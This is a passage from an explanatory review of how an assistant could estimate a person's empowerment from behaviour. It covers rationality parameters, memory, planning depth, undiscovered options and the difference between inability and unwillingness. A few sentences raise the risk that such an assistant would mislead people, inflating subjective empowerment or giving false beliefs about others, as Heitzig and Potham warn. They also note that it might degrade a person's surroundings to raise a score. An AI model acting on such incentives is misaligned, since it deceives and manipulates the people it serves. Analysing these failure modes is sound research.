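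Someone still has to decide which options are alike. Two paths of the same length may be interchangeable to a robot that measures only distance, but not to a wheelchair user if one has steps. Bobu and colleagues also used their model to infer 12 people's preferences from how they guided a robot arm. With one demonstration at a time, the model generally gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule when the robot compared the demonstration with few alternatives, but it gave less consistent answers when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. These experiments tested how well the model predicted choices and inferred preferences, so they support the remedy as a model of choice but don't show that it improves an empowerment estimate.

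### One person, several values of β

People give some kinds of feedback more reliably than others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared two ways for a person to tell a robot what they want: demonstrating a path through a coloured grid, or saying which of two paths is better. Seven people did both. The researchers had made the controls for demonstrating slippery, so demonstrations contained more mistakes. The robot inferred new goals better from demonstrations when the researchers fitted β separately for each kind of feedback, using tasks where the person's goal was known, than when they assumed β = 1. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people nearly always got right. The gain was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

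Simulations in the same study showed that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks something one unit worse than the best option, the probability that their true preferences would produce this choice is at most $e^{-\beta}$. That is 37% at β = 1 but about 0.005% at β = 10, so a robot that assumes β = 10 almost rules out the person's true preferences after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when inferring what people want. But when an assistant chooses how many options to offer, underestimating β also does harm, because the assistant withholds options that the person could use.

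Heitzig and Potham cite this study when they let β depend on the state, but the study varied β by the kind of feedback, not by where the person was. If β depends on the place, the assistant may lead people somewhere with fewer options because they choose better there. Suppose a busy hall offers eight options and a quiet office four, and the person has β = 2 in the hall and β = 4 in the office. With ζ = 2 and a value of 1 for the option they want, their goal-attainment power is 1.08 bits in the hall and 1.85 bits in the office, so the assistant will lead them to the office. If it assumed β = 2 in both places, or β = 4 in both, it would lead them to the hall.

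This often helps, because a person who can't think over the noise really does have more control in the quiet room. But β measured from behaviour also reflects how much the person cares. The formula depends only on β times value, so if someone who usually glances at the departure board reads it twice before a job interview, their β appears to have risen. Heitzig and Potham's model gives every goal a value of 1, so the extra care would count as better choosing. An assistant that learned β this way could steer people towards stressful situations because they make fewer mistakes there.

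### Forgetting

Ghosal and colleagues also tested how well fitting β compensates for systematic errors. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who fixated on the most intense part of an experience, or who overrated the chance of good outcomes. They scored the robot's regret from 0 (as good as knowing the person's preferences) to 1 (as bad as acting at random). For a person with both of the first two biases, fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly, though the margins of error were wide. Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting value changed with what the person wanted, so a value learned on one task was wrong for the next.

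Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, replace the single number with a specific cause, faulty memory. Their simulated users choose sensibly given what they remember. A user starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze and can see only the squares around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward by going to the arm of the T that has the same object. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps, but if the user has three such sightings, the chance that at least one survives is 52%.

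Zhu and colleagues trained a separate user for each of 11 values of θ. The user with perfect memory looked into the room once and went straight to the right arm. The user at θ = 0.4 looked at the object for longer, and the user at θ = 0.7 sometimes forgot it on the way and went back to check. The user with no memory skipped the room and guessed. Going back looks like a mistake to an observer who assumes that the user remembers the object. A Boltzmann model could account for it only by lowering β, but that would predict wandering in all directions rather than a walk straight back to the room.

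To infer θ from behaviour, an assistant keeps many candidate values and, for each one, many simulated versions of what the user might remember. After every move, it gives more weight to the candidates under which that move was likely. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.009 after 100 steps, although θ values of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart early on. These results are close to a best case because the simulated users forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed, and the assistant knew the maze and how each kind of user would behave.

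The assistant could then stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to mostly leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or below. From 0.4 to 0.8, it gave reminders and some directions. From 0.9, where the user would forget a reminder almost at once, it relied more on directions. The simulated users always believed reminders but followed directions only when they were unsure, which made reminders more effective than they might be with real people. Zhu and colleagues measured reward minus the penalty for helping, not empowerment.

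Whether an empowering assistant would give the reminder depends on its list of goals. If the goals are "left arm" and "right arm", the user has 1 bit of goal-attainment power with or without a reminder, because a user who has forgotten the ball can still walk to either arm. Ordinary empowerment is also 1 bit in both cases. If the goals are instead "the matching arm" and "the other arm", the user reaches each goal only half the time without a reminder, and a reminder raises their power from −1 bit to 1 bit (with ζ = 2).

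A limit on information processing works best as a model of errors that shrink when people have more time or more reason to care. Errors caused by false beliefs don't shrink this way. Someone who wrongly believes that the left arm is better goes left more often as β rises, so thinking harder about the choice makes the error more frequent. An assistant that gave this person a quiet room and fewer options would make the mistake more likely. To correct it, the assistant would need to tell them where the ball was.

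## Planning depth and options people do not notice

Telling someone a fact helps only if they can plan far enough ahead to use it. An estimator with a fixed horizon counts every outcome they could reach within that many steps, including outcomes that take more planning than they can do.

### When the horizon is too long or too short

In a hypothetical building, the entrance corridor forks in two, and each branch keeps forking until, after ten forks, there are 1,024 rooms. Exactly one series of turns leads to each room. An estimator with a horizon of 10 puts a visitor's empowerment at $\log_2 1{,}024$, or 10 bits. The visitor wants one particular room but can see only three forks ahead, so they have to guess the first seven turns. On average, they come within sight of the room once in 128 visits.

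If every room is a possible goal, the visitor's goal-attainment power is −4 bits with ζ = 2. With ζ = 1, which gives no extra weight to reliability, it is 3 bits, the same as in a building with three forks and eight rooms. The other seven forks raise the estimate by 7 bits but don't increase what the visitor can bring about.

Signs at the first fork and every third fork after it could list the next three turns for each room. The visitor could then reach any room they wanted, and their goal-attainment power would rise to 10 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 10 bits with or without the signs, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to put them up.

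An assistant that plans over too short a horizon overlooks slow projects. If it looks three steps ahead, it calculates no loss from locking a door ten steps away. It can overlook distant options even when the person could reach them without planning far ahead. If each step is a week, for example, it calculates no loss from cancelling the last lesson of a ten-week course, which the resident could easily have finished by turning up every Tuesday.

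The available computation often limits the horizon. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an agent on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent maximised its empowerment over five moves and stayed near one corner, because its horizon didn't reach the other. The researchers ruled out a horizon of ten because it required too much computation. An assistant that adopted a limit like this would treat a constraint of the computer as a fact about the person.

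### How far ahead people plan

The most detailed estimates of planning depth come from games, where researchers can record every choice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, explores the most promising continuations first and drops the poor ones. It also omits some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model has found when it stops searching.

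The model matched individual players best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves. Those include the opponent's replies, so a depth of six covers only three of the player's own moves. Even this may be too high, since players' own accounts and some earlier studies gave lower numbers, and the estimate falls if the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. The later moves in the plan are also vaguer than the first few. The model predicted about 41% of moves in games between people, which is far above chance, but people may still be planning in some other way.

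Noticing options mattered at least as much as planning depth. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their ratings rose by 90 points on the scale that chess players use. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5 but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more. An estimator that accounted for extra time only by lengthening the planning horizon would have wrongly predicted that they would play better.

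People also search some directions more thoroughly than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes by pressing one of two keys, for a set number of moves from two to eight. Each move won or lost a known amount. The route to the biggest win, 140, could pass through a loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. People facing a loss of 140 could avoid it without lowering their total, because an equally good route always existed, but people facing a loss of 70 ended up with less if they avoided it.

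A model that examined every sequence to the end favoured the option people took in 77% of choices, and the best model did so in 91%. The best model assumed that people could give up on a sequence at any step, with a separate probability for the steps right after a big loss, and that they favoured boxes that had paid off before. By its estimates, 40 of the 46 people gave up more often after a big loss than elsewhere, and they did so just as much when it cost them money. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this didn't explain why they gave up more often after big losses. They would accept a big loss at the start of a three-move sequence if the reward behind it was big enough, but tended to miss the opportunity when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

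These results suggest replacing the sharp horizon with a probability of planning further at each step. Suppose a person stops planning with probability 0.2 after an ordinary step and 0.5 after a big loss (rates chosen only for illustration). They then consider a reward four steps away $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time. If one of the three steps before it is a big loss, this falls to $0.8^2 \times 0.5$, or 32%. An estimator with a horizon of four counts both rewards in full. With the probabilistic horizon, an assistant could account for the benefit of lending someone the deposit on a flat, which removes the loss that stops them from considering the move at all.

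Both experiments measured choices in games, not empowerment, so the step from planning depth to bits is a calculation.

### From games to daily life

The planning depth measured in a game depends partly on that game. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people with simulated planners on eight groups of puzzles, which required looking between one and eight steps ahead. In every group, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required best matched people's first attempts. The paper therefore gives no single number that an assistant could use as a person's planning horizon. Depth also depends on experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a search about five moves deep to represent experts with hours of practice, and contrasts it with the quick, shallow simulation that people use when a game is new to them.

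Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call the four-in-a-row game relatively simple, and van Opheusden and colleagues limit their model to two-player games without chance. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, said on Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. One difference is that a player can see every legal move on the board, while a cook can't see everything they could make by looking around a kitchen.

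A person's planning steps can also be larger than an estimator's. Someone who plans to shop, cook and eat has looked three steps ahead, although each step contains hundreds of movements. Subgoals like these let a short plan cover a long time, much as the simulated agent of Anthony and colleagues built long plans from short ones. If an estimator sets the horizon to three because people plan three steps ahead, but counts each movement as a step, it will cover only the first three movements of the shopping trip.

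Habits extend people's reach without any planning. *Models of morality* describes a habit-like system that values actions by how they turned out before, without considering what they will lead to now. A commuter can change trains twice this way while thinking about something else. But habits work only for familiar destinations, and they persist when circumstances change. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, one box offered a choice between losing 20 and gaining 20. The losing move was usually worth making because it led towards the biggest win. When people had only one move left and couldn't reach the win, they still made the losing move about 40% of the time.

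Calendars, recipes and signs also store part of a plan, so the person doesn't have to hold that part in mind. An assistant that measured someone's planning depth without their calendar would underestimate them. If it measured their planning depth with the calendar, its estimate would be too high on the day they lost it.

### A safe with a million codes

People can also miss an option that is only one step away. For example, a resident may have a wall safe that opens with only one of a million possible codes and not know which one. Whether they control the safe depends on how control is defined.

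One answer is that an option counts if it is physically possible. The resident's fingers can type the right code, so they can open the safe or leave it closed, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. An old example from John Locke supports leaving knowledge out of it. A man is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes up and gladly stays, unaware of the lock, but Locke held that he is not at liberty to leave. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't know that a door is open is arguably still free to leave.

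This view protects options that people haven't discovered yet, such as a fire escape behind a curtain. An assistant following it would also add options and do nothing more. Twenty such safes would add 20 bits to the resident's empowerment, even though the resident couldn't open any of them.

A second answer is that the person must know of the option. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a man is imprisoned in a room with an unlocked door that opens inwards, as long as it doesn't occur to him to pull. On this view the assistant should tell the resident about the safe. But the resident would then know only that some code opens it, not which one, and still couldn't open it.

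Logicians who study strategy have a precise way to describe this. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, discuss a robber in a bank vault, where the door shuts on anyone who types a wrong code. The robber knows that a winning action exists but not which one it is. Write $Q$ for all the situations that the person can't tell apart, here one for each possible code:

- Some action works: $\exists a$ such that $a$ works in the actual situation.
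- The person knows that some action works: $\forall q \in Q\ \exists a$ such that $a$ works in $q$.
- The person knows an action that works: $\exists a\ \forall q \in Q$ such that $a$ works in $q$.

The last two conditions differ only in the order of "for all" and "there exists". A person can know that some action works even if the right code differs between situations, but this doesn't help them if they can't tell the situations apart. To know an action that works, they need one code that is right in all of them. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) makes a related distinction between "objective" ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, and "subjective" ability, which requires one that succeeds from every state the person considers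 possible.

An assistant could require the stronger kind of knowledge and teach the resident the code. But any knowledge requirement gives no weight to options that people don't yet know about but would easily find. A guest in a dark hotel room doesn't know where the light switch is but will find it in seconds by feeling along the wall near the door. If only known options count, an assistant would calculate no loss from removing the switch.

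That case supports a third answer, that the person must be able to find the option with reasonable effort. At five seconds per attempt, the resident would need about 29 days without sleep, on average, to find the code by trial and error. A hint that leaves 100 candidates cuts this to about four minutes. Someone with unlimited attempts also satisfies the logicians' stronger condition, because trying every code in order works whatever the code is. The robber gets one attempt, so he has no such strategy. How much a person needs to know therefore depends on the horizon, because a longer one gives them more time to search.

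On this view, the assistant should put the code where the resident can find it, such as in the folder where they keep such things. It could also tell them the code whenever they ask. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that a company can hire consultants to work out a strategy that its own staff then carry out. An assistant that supplies the code gives the resident a similar ability, as long as the assistant is available.

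The difficulty is deciding how much search effort is reasonable, and for whom. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Heitzig and Potham cite in support of a duty to empower others, judges people's situations by what they can do and be rather than by what they own. In Sen's capability approach, conversion factors determine how much a person gets out of a resource. A bicycle provides transport only if its owner can ride, the roads are usable, and custom allows that person to ride. Conversion factors also apply to the folder, since one resident finds the code in two minutes and another can't read the language it is in. Someone who doesn't know the safe exists won't look, however short the search would be. The findability test therefore needs a model of how each person searches, and the assistant could get that model wrong too.

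An assistant could use different tests for adding and removing options. It would count a new option only once the person could find it with reasonable effort, but count the removal of any physically available option as a loss. It would then get no credit for adding safes that nobody can open, and it would leave in place light switches the person had not discovered. However, it would also count a loss when it removed useless options from an overlong menu, so it would tend to leave the clutter there.

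### Empowerment calculated from what the person knows

Several researchers have recently included the agent's knowledge in the formula itself. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes. The safe gives the resident 1 bit of objective empowerment, calculated with the actual code. The resident believes each code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the same formula gives about half a millionth of a bit of subjective empowerment.

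In one example, a simulated agent in a maze can go left, go right, or go to a cue that shows where the cheese is. One side has cheese and the other an electric shock, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't leave either side once there. Before it sees the cue, left and right look the same, so it has two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After it sees the cue, all three moves have different predictable results, and it has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If it goes left or right without seeing the cue, its empowerment is zero from then on.

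If we fix the true position of the cheese in the calculation, as with the wiring of the two lamps, empowerment is 1.58 bits from the start and the cue does not increase it. An assistant that knew where the cheese was and used this method would calculate no gain in empowerment from telling the person.

Subjective empowerment corrects this but creates an incentive to mislead. A disconnected office thermostat gives workers several bits of subjective empowerment if they believe it works. Wilson and colleagues use "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do given its errors, but say they have no workable definition of it. Goal-attainment power is harder to inflate because it counts only what the modelled person reaches, and turning a disconnected thermostat doesn't make anyone warmer. Even so, Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant might give people false beliefs about how others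 will behave when accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They add that sharing information isn't always enough, since an assistant may make discoveries that only it can understand.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate empowerment from the agent's beliefs about which corner has food, but their formula is open-loop, so it ignores anything the agent would see along the way. In the cheese maze, a two-move calculation still gives 1 bit, because an agent that has already committed to its second move can't use the cue. An agent that looks at the cue and then decides has 1.58 bits. The same flaw would lead an assistant to undervalue an information desk, which is useful only to people who haven't yet decided where to go.

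In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) measures control and knowledge separately. Csaky calculates control with every hidden fact fixed, so the safe counts as a full bit, and measures knowledge by how uncertain the agent still is about the facts that matter. Csaky proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment and learn nothing about the hidden facts, or know all of them and have no empowerment.

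One of Csaky's test worlds contains a hidden fact with 16 possible values and an irrelevant device that the agent can set in 256 ways. An agent that maximised empowerment chose the device, learned nothing about the fact and succeeded at the task 6.2% of the time, the same as guessing. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the fact succeeded every time. Csaky designed this small world to expose the problem, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The agents were also exploring for themselves rather than helping people.

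The separation would still be useful to an assistant. Csaky proves that settling a question takes at least as many bits of extra information as there are bits of remaining uncertainty, or about 20 for the safe. An assistant that recorded 1 bit of control and 20 bits of missing knowledge could see that the resident needed the code more than a second safe. The designer would have to specify which facts matter, a choice that Csaky calls normative. Those facts would presumably include the code to the resident's own safe but not the code to the neighbour's.

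## Telling inability from unwillingness

Suppose an assistant notices that a resident never takes the stairs. The resident may be unable to climb them, or may not want to go up. A stairlift would open the upper floor to a resident who can't climb, but it wouldn't add to what an able resident can reach. Closing that floor would take an option away from an able resident, even if they never use it, but not from one who can't climb.

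Bayes' rule shows how much the assistant can learn by watching. Suppose it starts with even odds, and an able resident would use the stairs on 5% of days. After $n$ days without use,

$$\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95^{n}}{0.5 \times 1}$$

After twenty days the ratio is 0.36, so there is about a 26% chance that the resident is able. A single trip upstairs would show that they are.

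This calculation assumes that every able resident goes up sometimes. If half of able residents never want to, the same record tells the assistant much less:

| Days without use | Chance of being able, if all able residents go up on 5% of days | Chance of being able, if half of them never want to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 40% |
| 60 | 4% | 34% |
| 365 | under 0.001% | 33% |

The last column never falls below one third, because a resident who can't climb the stairs and one who never wants to would both be certain to leave them unused. Each further day without use therefore leaves the odds between these two explanations at two to one, where the assistant's starting assumptions put them.

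### What a contented person scores

Effective empowerment doesn't separate the two cases either, because it depends only on what the person actually does. If we treat each day as one choice between going up and staying down, an able resident who goes up on 5% of days scores 0.29 bits. An able resident who never wants to go up has an ordinary empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of zero, the same as a resident who can't go up. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a practical reason for using the measure anyway: an assistant has records only of how the person behaves now, not of how they would behave with a more powerful strategy.

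The measure also gives the assistant an odd incentive. If the assistant made the ground floor draughty enough that the resident no longer preferred it, and the resident then picked a floor at random each day, the resident's score would rise to 1 bit.

Goal revelation has the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it is zero whenever someone behaves the same way whatever their goal. They also divide an observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal into two parts. The first comes from different goals leading to the same behaviour, as when the resident stays in the armchair whether they would like a nap or a book from upstairs. The second comes from different behaviour leading to the same outcome, as when the resident tries the stairs and ends up back at the bottom. An observer can distinguish staying in the armchair from a failed climb with a sensor that records attempts, but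 not with one that records only which room the resident is in.

Goal-attainment power depends on what the person would achieve if they wanted to be upstairs, so a resident who can climb the stairs but is content to stay downstairs can still score highly. Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring people's actual goals, partly because goals can't be identified from behaviour. But if the resident has never tried the stairs, the assistant can't predict from their behaviour how they would manage.

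### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The person's behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward. So an assistant that could predict the person perfectly in every situation still couldn't rule out any reward function.

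Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably let the assistant tell inability from unwillingness. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into a complete explanation. The explanation could be that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, that they want to do exactly what they do and always succeed, or that they want to avoid everything they do and always pick the worst action.

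Most people would explain a person's behaviour by particular tastes and biases. That explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, and their result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The problem of opposites doesn't depend on that claim. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

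They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as acting sensibly. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

The theorem is less damaging to an empowering assistant than to one that tries to satisfy preferences, because an empowering assistant mainly needs to know what the person can do. If the resident carries a suitcase upstairs once, they can climb stairs, whatever their reasons. But if the assistant has never seen them do something, it still can't tell from their behavior whether they are unable or unwilling. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the assistant knows how the environment responds to every action. If it is also unsure how well the resident's knees work, even more explanations fit the resident's behavior.

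Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour, and find that both fields face this ambiguity. They also describe a model that is useful without resolving it. The model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A route planner can recommend a flat road without knowing whether the traveller can't manage hills or just dislikes them, but an assistant deciding whether an electric bicycle would open up new places for the traveller needs to know. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that if a model leaves out a constraint, the reward it learns can reflect that constraint, which here would mean mistaking the traveller's weak legs for a dislike of hills.

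An assistant can also keep every explanation that fits the person's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for AI agents, whose behaviour only partly reveals how they model the world, and works out which actions remain possible in a new situation. Most methods also assume that the person already acts nearly as well as they can, which is a problem when the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It proves guarantees for some kinds of learner and shows that in other settings no guarantee is possible.

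### Options the person did not have

To infer a person's preferences from a choice, an assistant has to assume what else they could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and paying more.

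Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error a robot can make about a person's available options, with 24 cases of each. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them through a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred their preferences and acted on them. The table gives the robot's average regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal was worth a reward of 2.

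| Could the person take the best path? | Error in the robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for the average in the last row. In the first two rows, the average harm and benefit cancel exactly. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the real list with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret.

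The last row is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, which makes the robot infer the opposite of the truth. For example, suppose someone with a bad knee likes short walks. They can get to the shop by a 40-minute or a 60-minute route, and they take the 40-minute one. The robot wrongly thinks they could also have taken a 10-minute path with steps or a 20-minute path with a stile. It starts with even odds on whether they like short or long walks, and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and one unit of value per 20 minutes. With the correct list, it would put the chance that they like long walks at 27%. Adding the two impossible paths raises this to 67%. If the robot also doesn't know about the 60-minute route, the chance rises to 84%, because the person seems to have picked the longest walk available.

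Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of the person's options, which is less likely to leave out one the person really has. In the walking example, this improves the estimate from 84% to 67%, which is still wrong. A generous list also overestimates the person's empowerment, because it counts the path with the stile as one they can take. The list that does the least harm when the assistant interprets choices may therefore be a poor one for measuring what the person can reach.

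The two kinds of error also differ in how easily the assistant can discover them. If a person does something that isn't on the assistant's list of their options, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe behaviour. Watching the person can correct an underestimate, unless the assistant has already blocked the option they would have used. Watching rarely exposes an overestimate as clearly, because a person who can't take an option looks the same as one who doesn't want to. These results come from small simulated worlds with mostly random lists of options, so they show which errors can do serious harm but not how often assistants make them.

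### Mistaken beliefs about how a device responds

A person may also be willing and physically able, but wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) explain mistakes this way. They assume that the user chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with values calculated from the user's beliefs about how the device responds. The assistant watches the user attempt tasks with known goals and infers which beliefs about the device's physics would make those attempts sensible. When the user next presses a button, the assistant works out where the user expected to go and takes the action that actually leads there.

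In one simulation, the user believed the arrow keys set an object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The user kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred this false belief, and the user went almost straight to the target with the method's help.

Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, the landing game that Du and colleagues also used. The players acted as though they underestimated gravity, and the version of the game that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real one. With assistance, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and they took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

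The assistance helped, but this doesn't show that false beliefs caused the crashes. A player who knows the physics but reacts late might also look like someone playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may understand a device and still be unable to plan with all its details. The distinction matters because an explanation could correct a false belief but wouldn't shorten a reaction time. The assistance might also have helped players regardless of their beliefs, because it lowered the craft's average speed by 30%. The study measured landings and opinions but did not measure empowerment.

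The method also requires a set of tasks whose goals are known in advance, which a household assistant rarely has. With only one task, any action could be explained by assuming that the user expected it to lead straight to the goal. That explanation is harder to maintain across several tasks with different goals, and the landing game had nine possible landing sites. In a simulated grid world, learning the goal and the beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

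### Changing the difficulty or the incentive

Young children can tell inability from unwillingness when they know what someone likes. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, showed five- and six-year-olds two puppets, a short box and a tall box. The children knew that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers and that Grover liked both equally. When both treats were on the short box, both puppets took the cookie. When the cookie was on the tall box, both took the cracker. The experimenter, who had said that only one puppet could climb the tall box, then asked which one couldn't. Twelve of the 16 children picked Cookie Monster, although neither puppet had tried to climb. In a second version with other treats, Grover had a favourite and Cookie Monster didn't, and 13 of 16 children picked Grover.

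The reasoning compares rewards with costs. A puppet should climb if

$$R_{\text{favourite}} - R_{\text{other}} > C_{\text{tall}} - C_{\text{short}}$$

where $R$ is how much it likes a treat and $C$ is how hard a box is for it to climb. For Grover the left side is zero, so not climbing reveals nothing. For Cookie Monster it is large, so not climbing suggests that the right side is larger still. Children could also set up the test themselves. When they had to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favourite treat on the tall box. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, report the same pattern in four experiments with 96 children.

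A strong incentive can do the same for the resident. Suppose that after a year of the unused staircase, the chance that the resident is able to climb it has settled at one third, and more ordinary days won't lower it further. Then a grandchild calls down for them to come and see something. If an able resident would go up nine times in ten, and this resident doesn't, the chance that they are able drops to about 5%.

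However, the assistant has to know that the incentive is strong for this particular person. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told the children what the puppets liked, and they leave open whether children can work out preferences and abilities at the same time. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* has a similar ambiguity and offers two readings of its result: the toddlers may have thought that the character with the harder climb needed help more, or that it valued the top of the hill more.

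An assistant that can observe a person's effort still needs to know their incentive, because effort doesn't always rise with ability. *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which people with low ability work hard on easy tasks, where their effort decides whether they succeed, while people with high ability make little effort. On difficult tasks, the pattern reverses. An assistant that sees someone making little effort therefore has to know how hard the task is before concluding anything about the person.

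Making the task easier tests whether the resident wants to go upstairs. If they still never go up after getting a stairlift, they probably don't want to. If they use it every day, the stairs were the obstacle, but the resident may have been able to climb them and found it unpleasant. An assistant also shouldn't create incentives carelessly. Moving the resident's medication upstairs would be very informative but cruel, and even a resident who can climb the stairs might fall. The assistant can learn more safely from times when the resident already has a reason to go upstairs.

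### Watching attempts fail

A failed attempt is good evidence of inability because it shows both that the person wanted to do something and that they had difficulty doing it. A resident who had no interest in the upper floor wouldn't grip the rail, climb three steps and turn back. An able resident might turn back once for an unrelated reason, such as remembering the kettle. But if able residents turn back on one attempt in ten and the failures are independent, three failures in a row reduce the odds that a resident is able by a factor of a thousand.

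People who keep failing often stop trying, and then this evidence disappears. *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026), which forecasts online learners' effort but doesn't measure their motivation directly, summarises research showing that repeated failure can undermine people's sense of competence and their persistence. If the resident tries the stairs on 5% of days and gives up after three failures, all the useful evidence comes in roughly the first two months. An assistant that arrives later sees only that the resident doesn't use the stairs, and may wrongly conclude that they never wanted to.

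The same mistake can affect how people treat one another. *Not So Innocent* found that when two characters refused to help, children judged the less competent one to be nicer, presumably because it had a better excuse. An observer who doesn't know that this character failed earlier can't make that allowance.

### Asking

The assistant can ask the resident. Suppose 90% of able residents would say "I could if I wanted to", and so would 20% of those who can't, out of pride or because they haven't tried recently. With these illustrative rates, that answer would raise the chance that the resident is able from 33% to 69%.

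An assistant that asked only whether a person is unable or unwilling to do something would miss barriers that come from their circumstances. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which creates simulated users for testing a health coach, sorts the barriers to healthy behaviour into capability, opportunity and motivation. Physical capability accounts for 9% of them and psychological capability, such as memory and knowledge, for 21%. Another 34% are matters of opportunity, such as cost, missing equipment or other people's objections. The categories also overlap, since low confidence in one's own ability is counted under motivation but may result from real failures.

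Even an honest answer can mislead, because people sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive, and Sen used them to argue against judging people's situations by how satisfied they say they are. A resident who has been unable to climb stairs for ten years may truthfully say that the upper floor doesn't interest them. They are both unable and unwilling to go up, but might become willing if they were able to.

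Asking the resident couldn't reveal whether their indifference to going upstairs depends on the stairs, but a month with a borrowed stairlift could. If they start spending their afternoons upstairs, it did. If they don't, the assistant has learned less, because a month may be too short to undo ten years of habit.

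## Learned models of people outside their training data

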